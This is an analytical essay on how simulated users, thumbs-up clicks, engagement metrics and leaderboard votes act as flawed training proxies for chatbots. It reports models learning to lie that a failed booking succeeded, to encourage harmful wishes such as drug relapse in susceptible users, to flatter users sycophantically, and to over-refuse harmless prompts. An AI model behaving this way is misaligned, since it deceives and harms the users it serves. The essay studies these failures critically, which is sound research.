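Training makes highly rated behaviour more common whether or not real users would like it, so a wrong rating acts like any other faulty reward. Unrealistic messages can do harm even if every rating is correct, because they change what the assistant practises. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if the assistant knows the relevant facts and 0.4 if it doesn't, and asking for them first lowers the value by 0.1. If 95% of simulated users give all the facts in their first message, answering at once is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.97 on average, and always asking first is worth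 0.9. If only 40% of real users do so, answering at once is worth 0.64 and asking first is still worth 0.9. Training with these simulated users would therefore favour answering at once, even though always asking first works better with real users. An assistant could learn to ask only when facts are missing, but it could practise this in only one simulated conversation in 20.

### People in the simulator's place

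In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. Normally a language model plays the customer, following written instructions. The researchers instead gave the instructions for 165 tasks to 451 paid participants, with three people attempting each task. They used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout and compared the participants with 31 simulators.

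In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The participant took eight turns and GPT-4o took three. The averages show similar differences.

| Behaviour | People | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
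| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages expressing certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

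When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain or bluntly repeat themselves, while simulators tended to apologise and suggest something else. The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the others because it comes from counts of certain words and phrases in all messages, without a check on whether the agent had just made a mistake. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini switched approach less often than people did (8% of messages against 12%), so simulators don't all differ from people in the same direction.

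The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators gave a higher success rate than people did, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that these simulators make the test too easy. Participants' mistakes could also explain part of the gap. τ-bench counts a task as a success only if the final database matches the expected one, so a participant who misread the instructions could cause a failure that a more exact simulator would avoid. The researchers used an LLM judge to remove conversations with poor role-play, but small mistakes may have remained.

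### The User-Sim Index

The study combines its comparisons into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of six components. Four of them cover communication style, information given, clarification and reaction to errors. If M is the simulator's figure for some behaviour and H is the human one, the behaviour scores

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 48, and its use of short messages scores 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) = 7. Each of the four components is the average of the scores for several such behaviours.

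The fifth component compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, found the gap between the two rates in each band, and subtracted the weighted average gap from 100. The sixth component is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's ratings and people's ratings in a survey after each conversation.

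The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0,

with communication style as its weakest component. Comparing the groups of participants with one another gave 92.7, which serves as the human level. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within the GPT family.

Weighting the components equally keeps the index simple, but they may not matter equally for training. For example, a simulator that overuses dashes gets a lower style score, but the dashes probably have little effect on what an assistant learns. A simulator that gives every order number without being asked could do more harm to training.

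Prompting the simulated user to behave more realistically didn't fix the problem. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The researchers tested a single prompt on a small set of tasks, so a better prompt might still work.

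### Ratings and rule-based success

Zhou, Sun and colleagues had people and models rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than the participants' by 18% of the scale for the agent's overall performance and by 55% for its human-likeness. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

Inflated ratings can be harmless in training, since adding the same amount to every rating leaves the ranking unchanged. The index averages the size of the differences, so it can't distinguish this harmless uniform inflation from a tendency to overrate the wrong conversations.

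τ-bench's own rule, which checks the database instead of using ratings, doesn't reproduce human judgment either. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The two verdicts were only weakly associated (0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1), and ratings of efficiency and other qualities were almost the same whether or not a conversation passed. The rule can reject a valid alternative solution, and later audits found errors in the benchmark. But participants could also be wrong, for instance by not noticing that the agent had changed the wrong booking. A reward based on one measure would therefore neglect the other, and these results don't establish which is closer to what customers need.

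The participants were also role-playing. Someone paid to return an imaginary air purifier loses nothing if the refund never arrives, and may be more patient or less careful than a real customer. All the participants lived in the United States, and 89% reported English as their primary language. They also dealt with only one agent. When the researchers switched the agent to Gemini 3.1 Pro for five of the simulators, the simulators' ranking largely held, but no people talked to that agent.

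### Faults that realism scores miss

A realism score is itself a proxy for how useful a simulator is. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested several such scores using real sessions in which people and agents had made things such as web apps and games. They introduced ten faults into a simulator, so that some versions approved broken work, pursued a different goal from the original user's or favoured one agent over the others.

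The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten faults. Three other sets of measures detected five or six each, and the team's own set detected all ten. The team designed its set after finding gaps in the others, so its perfect result is less impressive than it sounds. The scoring also favours sets with many measures, because a set counted as detecting a fault if any one of its measures fell reliably.

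Some faults improved the scores. The unaltered simulator talked for longer than real users, so cutting its conversations short made its overall behaviour look more realistic. In VISTA, another of the sets, simulated users who approved broken work almost always scored higher than normal ones, even on the best measure.

The team then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. One simulator behaved most like the real users, but a different one best reproduced their ranking of the agents. A developer who chose a simulator for its realism could therefore get one that is worse for comparing agents.

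### Training against different simulators

A more direct test is to train assistants against different simulators and ask people to use the trained assistants. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) describes such a test for an earlier generation of dialogue systems, with hired workers as the users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran one on a chatbot with 3 billion parameters. They varied only the simulator, keeping the same starting assistant and training algorithm. The same two LLM judges scored every conversation, so the simulators supplied messages but no ratings.

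The simplest simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model told to role-play a user with a given goal. A second version began with a real user's opening message, and a third also received a persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth also began with a real opening message, but it used a version of the model fine-tuned on user messages from about 269,000 conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats with OpenAI's models.

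In the human study, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each held a conversation of at least five turns with two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the better reply at every turn. The assistants included the starting one and those trained against the plain role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. The researchers also compared the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, where LLM judges check each reply against a list of requirements. The table gives the first assistant's win rate in each pair, with 95% confidence intervals.

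| Pair | People | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain role-player vs starting assistant | 50.6% (46.5–54.9) | 55.4% (52.7–58.1) |
| Trained on fine-tuned simulator vs starting assistant | 58.1% (54.3–61.8) | 68.4% (65.8–71.0) |
| Trained on fine-tuned simulator vs trained on plain role-player | 57.3% (53.4–61.1) | 63.9% (61.2–66.6) |

People and WildBench both ranked the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator first, but its lead was much larger on WildBench. The writing tasks don't obviously explain the difference, since the assistant's largest WildBench lead over the one trained with the role-playing simulator was in creative writing. LLM judges supplied the training reward, so the assistants may have learned features that such judges rate more highly than people do, even though WildBench used different judges. The two tests also define a win differently, and on WildBench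 an assistant can win by meeting just one more requirement.

The plain role-player is a clear case of proxy drift. After training with this simulator, the assistant averaged 88.5 out of 100 from the judges in conversations with it, up from 68.5 before training. People had no detectable preference between the trained assistant and the starting one. Some participants found the trained assistant's replies thorough and polished, but they often described them as stiff and full of bullet points.

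The human study doesn't isolate the effect of learning from real messages, because the fine-tuned simulator also had real opening messages and the plain role-player did not. WildBench gives some idea of the separate effects. The assistant trained on a role-player with real openings beat the starting assistant 59.9% of the time, and adding personas raised this to 61.3%. But the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them only 51.0% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The fine-tuned simulator's assistant beat the one trained with personas 58.5% of the time, so the messages after the opening seem to matter too. The human study included neither of the assistants trained on a role-player with real openings.

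Larger role-playing models brought no significant improvement, but fine-tuned simulators did benefit from size, with most of the gain coming from the largest. Assistants trained on fine-tuned simulators with 7 billion, 14 billion and 32 billion parameters had win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% against the starting assistant on WildBench.

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The table shows the judges' average scores for three of the assistants.

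| User at test time | Starting assistant | Trained on plain role-player | Trained on fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second simulator, fine-tuned on later chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained on the role-player lost most of its advantage when the simulated user changed, while the other assistant did well with all three simulated users. A developer could run this test cheaply before involving people. Here, though, it would have overstated the improvement, because the assistant trained on the role-player still scored 12 points above the starting assistant with both fine-tuned users, and people saw no improvement. The test used the same judges as training, so changing the simulated user can't reveal errors in their ratings.

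The intervals in the human study reflect differences between participants but not between training runs, because the researchers trained only one assistant for each combination of simulator and starting model. They also trained an assistant without a simulator, by scoring single replies to real conversations. On WildBench, this assistant did as well as the fine-tuned simulator's assistant and beat all the role-players' assistants. WildBench also scores single replies, which suits this method. In conversations with simulated users, the fine-tuned simulator's assistant was slightly ahead.

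The fine-tuned simulator succeeded, while UserLM-8B, a model built in a similar way, scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, probably because the tasks differ. WildChat contains open-ended chats, while a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to have trouble with such instructions, so a simulator that is good for training a writing assistant may be useless for training a customer-service agent.

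### Singling out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the simulated user mainly supplied the reward. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings, including therapy-style chats and travel booking. According to their online summary, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, they prompted the simulator to rate each reply on a 10-point scale from the user's point of view.

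In the therapy setting, some simulated users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged harmful wishes, such as returning to drug use. When all users did this, the model learned to give such replies. When only 2% did, it learned to give them to those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart because each conversation began with a description of the user's character.

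Being rare does little to protect susceptible users, because training can reward different behaviour in different contexts. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy's probabilities for each prompt depend only on the rewards for that prompt. If the prompt shows that a user is susceptible, the number of other users doesn't matter, except that a rare type gives the model fewer chances to learn. Targeting these users also barely changes the average rating. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, and everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone honest advice earns an average of 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 3 = 8.88, and encouraging only the susceptible 2% raises it to 9.

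Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to Llama.

The therapy result depends on how the users were simulated. The researchers' prompts created users who reward harmful encouragement, and made their character visible to the model. The targeting persisted in a further test where the descriptions no longer called these users gullible, but the model still needed some recognisable difference between them and other users. The experiment shows that training can produce a model that finds and exploits such users if they exist, but not how many real users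 are like this or whether they would click thumbs-up. Williams and colleagues say that their simulated feedback isn't representative of real users in every setting, but consider it plausible for certain minorities of users.

The booking result needs weaker assumptions about users. When the booking tool failed, the simulated user couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Real users wouldn't have to be gullible to believe this. They would find out later, but the simulated conversations ended too soon for that. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling.

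The researchers did not test the method on people because of cost and ethical problems. They cite Wen and colleagues' user study as support, but the models in that study had no information about individual raters to exploit. Thumbs-up data from a deployed chatbot would be more direct evidence.

### The case for simulation

Cost is the most obvious argument for simulated users. One training run in Suh and colleagues' experiment used about 100,000 simulated conversations. They paid each participant in the human study $10 for a session with one main conversation, so at that rate the same run with people would cost about a million dollars. Simulation also spares people from talking to half-trained models and allows studies, such as the therapy experiment, that would be unethical with real patients.

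There is also some evidence that assistants trained this way can work with people. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to imitate conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides. They then trained the models on five kinds of interactive task, with a larger model playing the user. Across eight kinds of task, three of them new to the models, the best 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.57, compared with 0.31 for a model four times its size without this training.

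The researchers then had people play two guessing games with the trained models. In one, the model guesses what the user is thinking of. Each model solved 32 of 41 puzzles with people, compared with 25 and 23 when GPT-4o was the user. GPT-4o usually answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while people offered hints. In the other game, the model uncovers a hidden story. The smaller model scored 0.30 with people, compared with 0.18 with GPT-4o.

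These gains come from changing the user, not from training. No untrained model played with people, and the hints might have helped an untrained model just as much. The result shows that the trained models were able to use a kind of help that GPT-4o rarely gave. Rules determined whether a guess was correct, so the models couldn't score by pleasing the user.

People were more forthcoming than the simulator in these games and less forthcoming in customer service, so developers can't correct for the difference by making every simulated user less helpful. Some developers now train the simulator as well. *MIMESIS* (2026) treats the simulator as a training environment that is itself learned, and tests agents with users played by several other models. Agreement among simulators doesn't replace a check with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having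 people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the agents' ranking holds.

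## Evidence from deployed chatbots and public leaderboards

People using a chatbot for their own purposes have more at stake in its answers than paid participants do, and popular chatbots have millions of such users. Their reactions are the most direct evidence of proxy drift in practice. But companies often change several things in one update, publish little of their data and choose which failures to describe, so the cause of a problem is hard to establish.

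### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

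OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company considers these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can also favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

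OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, and the clicks score the flattering reply two points above the honest one. If the primary signal has weight w and the clicks have weight 1 − w, the honest reply's lead is

w · 1 − (1 − w) · 2 = 3w − 2.

Honesty leads flattery by 1 point when w = 1 and by 0.4 points when w = 0.8, but trails it by 0.2 points when w = 0.6. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of honesty over flattery by about 55 when w = 0.8 and by 0.14 when w = 0.6, although the primary signal is the same in both cases. By the covariance rule, flattery can therefore become more common even while the primary signal penalises it.

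OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one had much the same weakness as the new reward, in that flattery would improve both the training score and the test result if it earned clicks.

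Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI knows first-hand what it put in the update, which tests it ran and what its testers reported, but its account of the cause is less certain. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have caused the problem. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

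OpenAI would need to train the same model with and without the clicks to isolate their effect. Its detailed account reports no such experiment and doesn't quantify the increase in sycophancy. The incident shows that a model can pass a test based on users' approval and still be bad enough to withdraw within days, but it is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward was the main cause of the sycophancy.

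OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates and consider letting volunteers try some models early, but it did not promise to stop using clicks as a reward.

### Reward and engagement at Meta

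Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* paper (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, which it can measure only after people have used a model. So the team trained reward models on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply, and optimised the chat model against those reward models.

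After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions in week-long A/B tests, randomly assigning users to the new model or the current one. It measured breadth, the average share of the test's time periods in which a user engaged, and depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged. The win rate is how often the reward model preferred the new version's reply to its predecessor's. The table compares this proxy with the engagement it was meant to predict.

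| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
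| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Across the eight versions, the win rate on user traffic correlates at about 0.50 with the change in breadth and 0.11 with the change in depth. Without V12, the correlation with breadth rises to 0.85. These estimates are rough because there are only eight versions, and some of the gains had other causes. For example, V9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% in Meta's test, as much as V9's whole gain.

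V12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but the worst result for depth, which fell with a 95% confidence interval of about −5.6% to −0.2%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model into a region where the reward model was unreliable. This resembles the overoptimisation in experiments with a gold reward, but here the target was real users' behaviour. It is unclear what V12 learned to exploit. The paper's main text mentions its aggressive use of emojis, but the appendix records emojis in 16.7% of V12's replies and 20.2% of V10's.

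After this failure, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%, although the paper elsewhere gives the ceiling as 70%. A ceiling works like early stopping, since a very high win rate suggests that the model has moved far towards whatever the reward model scores highly. But the exact number has little support. V14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth, although the paper describes it as keeping to the stricter limit. V12 stands out more clearly by the gap between its two win rates, which was 27 points, compared with at most 11 for any other version. The evidence for both warning signs, a high win rate and a large gap, comes from a single failure.

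Meta's data also show how quickly a reward model can become outdated. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in its latest batch of logged conversations, but only 56–58% in the next three batches, which ran to the end of December. On annotators' own conversations, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50–51%, no better than guessing. The annotation guidelines had barely changed, so the likelier cause is a change in the conversations and replies. Retraining on the new comparisons restored the model's accuracy.

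Training on more recent prompts also helped. In an A/B test of two models trained from the same starting point, the one trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the one trained on older prompts.

Unwanted habits can come from sources other than the reward model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Rewarding a chatty tone, which tends to come with emojis, could also have contributed.

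### Clicks as a training target

Meta also trained models to predict whether users would, for example, continue the chat within ten minutes of a reply or give it a thumbs-up. In a small study, predictions of these two behaviours agreed well with the annotator-based reward model about which chatbot versions were better. But Nie and colleagues judged these models unfit for direct use in reinforcement learning because they had several biases that the chat model could exploit.

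One bias comes from late feedback. Users often don't react to a clarifying question and then reward the concrete answer that follows, so the predictor learns to favour long answers over questions. In the indemnity example, it would probably score reply B too low because reply B asks for the rest of the contract, even if that question makes a correct answer possible.

Users also tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when they and the characters exchange thanks and good wishes. The predictor then learns to associate flattery with approval. Meta's team thought this reproduced the sycophancy problem seen in ChatGPT.

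Another problem is that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests. The predictor can therefore predict reactions well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. This matters because a reply can change the kind of conversation, as when a character steers an ordinary chat towards romance. Otherwise it would do little harm, since training depends on score differences between replies to the same prompt. The predictors also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed before the reply.

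Because of these biases and V12's failure, Meta used the predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies, from which it selected training examples. The team reports that this kept win rates below 70% and prevented over-optimisation. It is unclear from the paper whether V12's reward included user-signal models, so V12's failure can't be confidently attributed to training on clicks.

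### Whether engagement is a sound target

Meta chose engagement as its target, and V12 failed by that standard. Engagement is a proxy for how much users benefit. It has some merit in an entertainment product, since people who keep coming back presumably enjoy it, and a chatbot that refuses harmless requests will drive them away. The model wrongly refused 48.8% of user prompts in V9 and 20.4% in V15.

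But a user may also return because the chatbot is hard to stop using or has replaced their friends, and in a week-long test that return counts as a success. A good answer can also end a conversation, as when the freelance designer gets a clear warning about her contract, closes the app and calls a lawyer. A vague answer might keep her typing. Nie and colleagues name well-being as one purpose of the product but don't include it in their measures of success.

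Skills that matter little for social chat can also decline. The Llama model that Meta started from scored 86.0% on MBPP, a programming benchmark, compared with 66.6% for V7 and 55.8% for V14. Scores on a mathematics benchmark fell from 68.0% to 50.5% by V7 but partly recovered to 58.7% by V14.

### Advice that people prefer

A more serious objection to engagement as a target is that people may return to a chatbot because it gives them bad advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examined this for personal conflicts. The study used 3,027 personal questions to compare 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, with human advice from professional columnists and popular Reddit comments. An LLM judge identified the replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done or planned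 to do.

The underlying figures show that the abstract's claim that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did describes a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. Of the replies that took a clear position, 39% of the human ones endorsed the user's action, compared with an average of about 87% for the models. The gap is 48 points, which matches the paper's chart. In relative terms, the models' rate was about 120% higher.

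Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the counts behind these rates in their preprint of the same title. Most replies took no clear position (68% of the human replies and 57% to 86% of the replies from each model). The models explicitly endorsed the user in about 25% of all their replies and explicitly disapproved in about 3%, while people endorsed the user in 12% and disapproved in 19%. The gap therefore reflects how rarely the models disapproved at least as much as how often they approved. Strangers on Reddit may also be blunter than the friends people would otherwise ask.

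The researchers also tested 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human rate is 0% because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, so some of the 51% could be ordinary disagreement. Cheng and colleagues report that the finding holds when they use crowdworkers' judgments as the baseline.

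They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives to a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the model either to take the participant's side or to disapprove.

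After the live chats, people whose model had taken their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, at 1.5 to 2.0 points for being in the right and 1.0 to 1.5 points for repair. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read supportive ones.

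People nevertheless preferred the supportive model. In the live chats, they rated its replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its influence on their judgment.

The comparison model wasn't neutral. Its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the difference between the groups combines the effect of support with the effect of condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, the researchers chose ambiguous kinds of conflict and nobody had established who was right, so some participants may have been correct to feel more confident. The main outcomes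 are intentions that people stated immediately afterwards, and it is unknown whether they later apologised.

Paid annotators, who judge other people's conversations, show a modest preference for agreement. In these experiments, the raters judged advice about their own behaviour, as users do when they click thumbs-up, and they gave higher ratings to the model that left them less willing to make amends. The researchers did not train a model on these ratings, so the experiments show that such ratings create an incentive for sycophancy, but not how strongly that incentive affects a trained model.

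### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena turns users' preferences into a public ranking. A visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons. Developers advertise their scores and use the votes to choose between versions of a model, so they can optimise for the ranking even without training on the votes.

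Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how a leaderboard score can mislead. Meta advertised a high Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before the release. Arena did not require developers to publish every variant's score. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

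Testing many variants and reporting the best one is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and chance errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the site then collects an equal number of new votes for that variant and pools them with the old ones, the excess halves to 10 points, and further votes shrink it towards zero.

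In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, estimated that testing multiple variants gives an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This corresponds to winning 51.6% of comparisons against an equally strong model. LMArena objected that a much larger figure in *The Leaderboard Illusion* came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. It also pointed out that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed.

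Fresh votes remove the effect of luck but not of real differences in appeal. If one of the 27 variants wins more votes because it is more flattering or uses more emojis, it will keep winning them. LMArena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is true if "best" means most popular with the site's visitors, but votes can't show whether the most popular variant is also the most accurate or useful.

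The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues analysed 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about the definition of "open". Singh and colleagues reported 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, a total of 38.6%.

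Access to Arena's prompts and votes could matter because developers can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an LLM judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that a model can adapt to the kind of prompts found on the site, but not how much its public ranking would rise.

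The critics recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting private tests, for example to three variants at a time. LMArena agreed to a weaker rule for developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel. It would mark the chosen model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

LMArena also publishes rankings with "style control", which addresses part of the problem of appeal. The method adds differences in length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

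log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + γ · (style of A − style of B).

The site estimates γ and the models' scores together from the votes. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds, and A's longer replies account for 0.25 of that 0.41. The style-controlled lead is then 0.16, or a 54% win rate. The adjustment can overcorrect if longer replies win because they contain more information. It also covers only the features in the formula, which don't include a confident tone, flattery or invented citations.

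*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive replies are to typical users with typical questions. That is too sweeping for questions whose answers visitors can check, such as whether a piece of code runs. It fits the question about the indemnity clause much better, because most visitors couldn't check the answer and style control doesn't help them do so.
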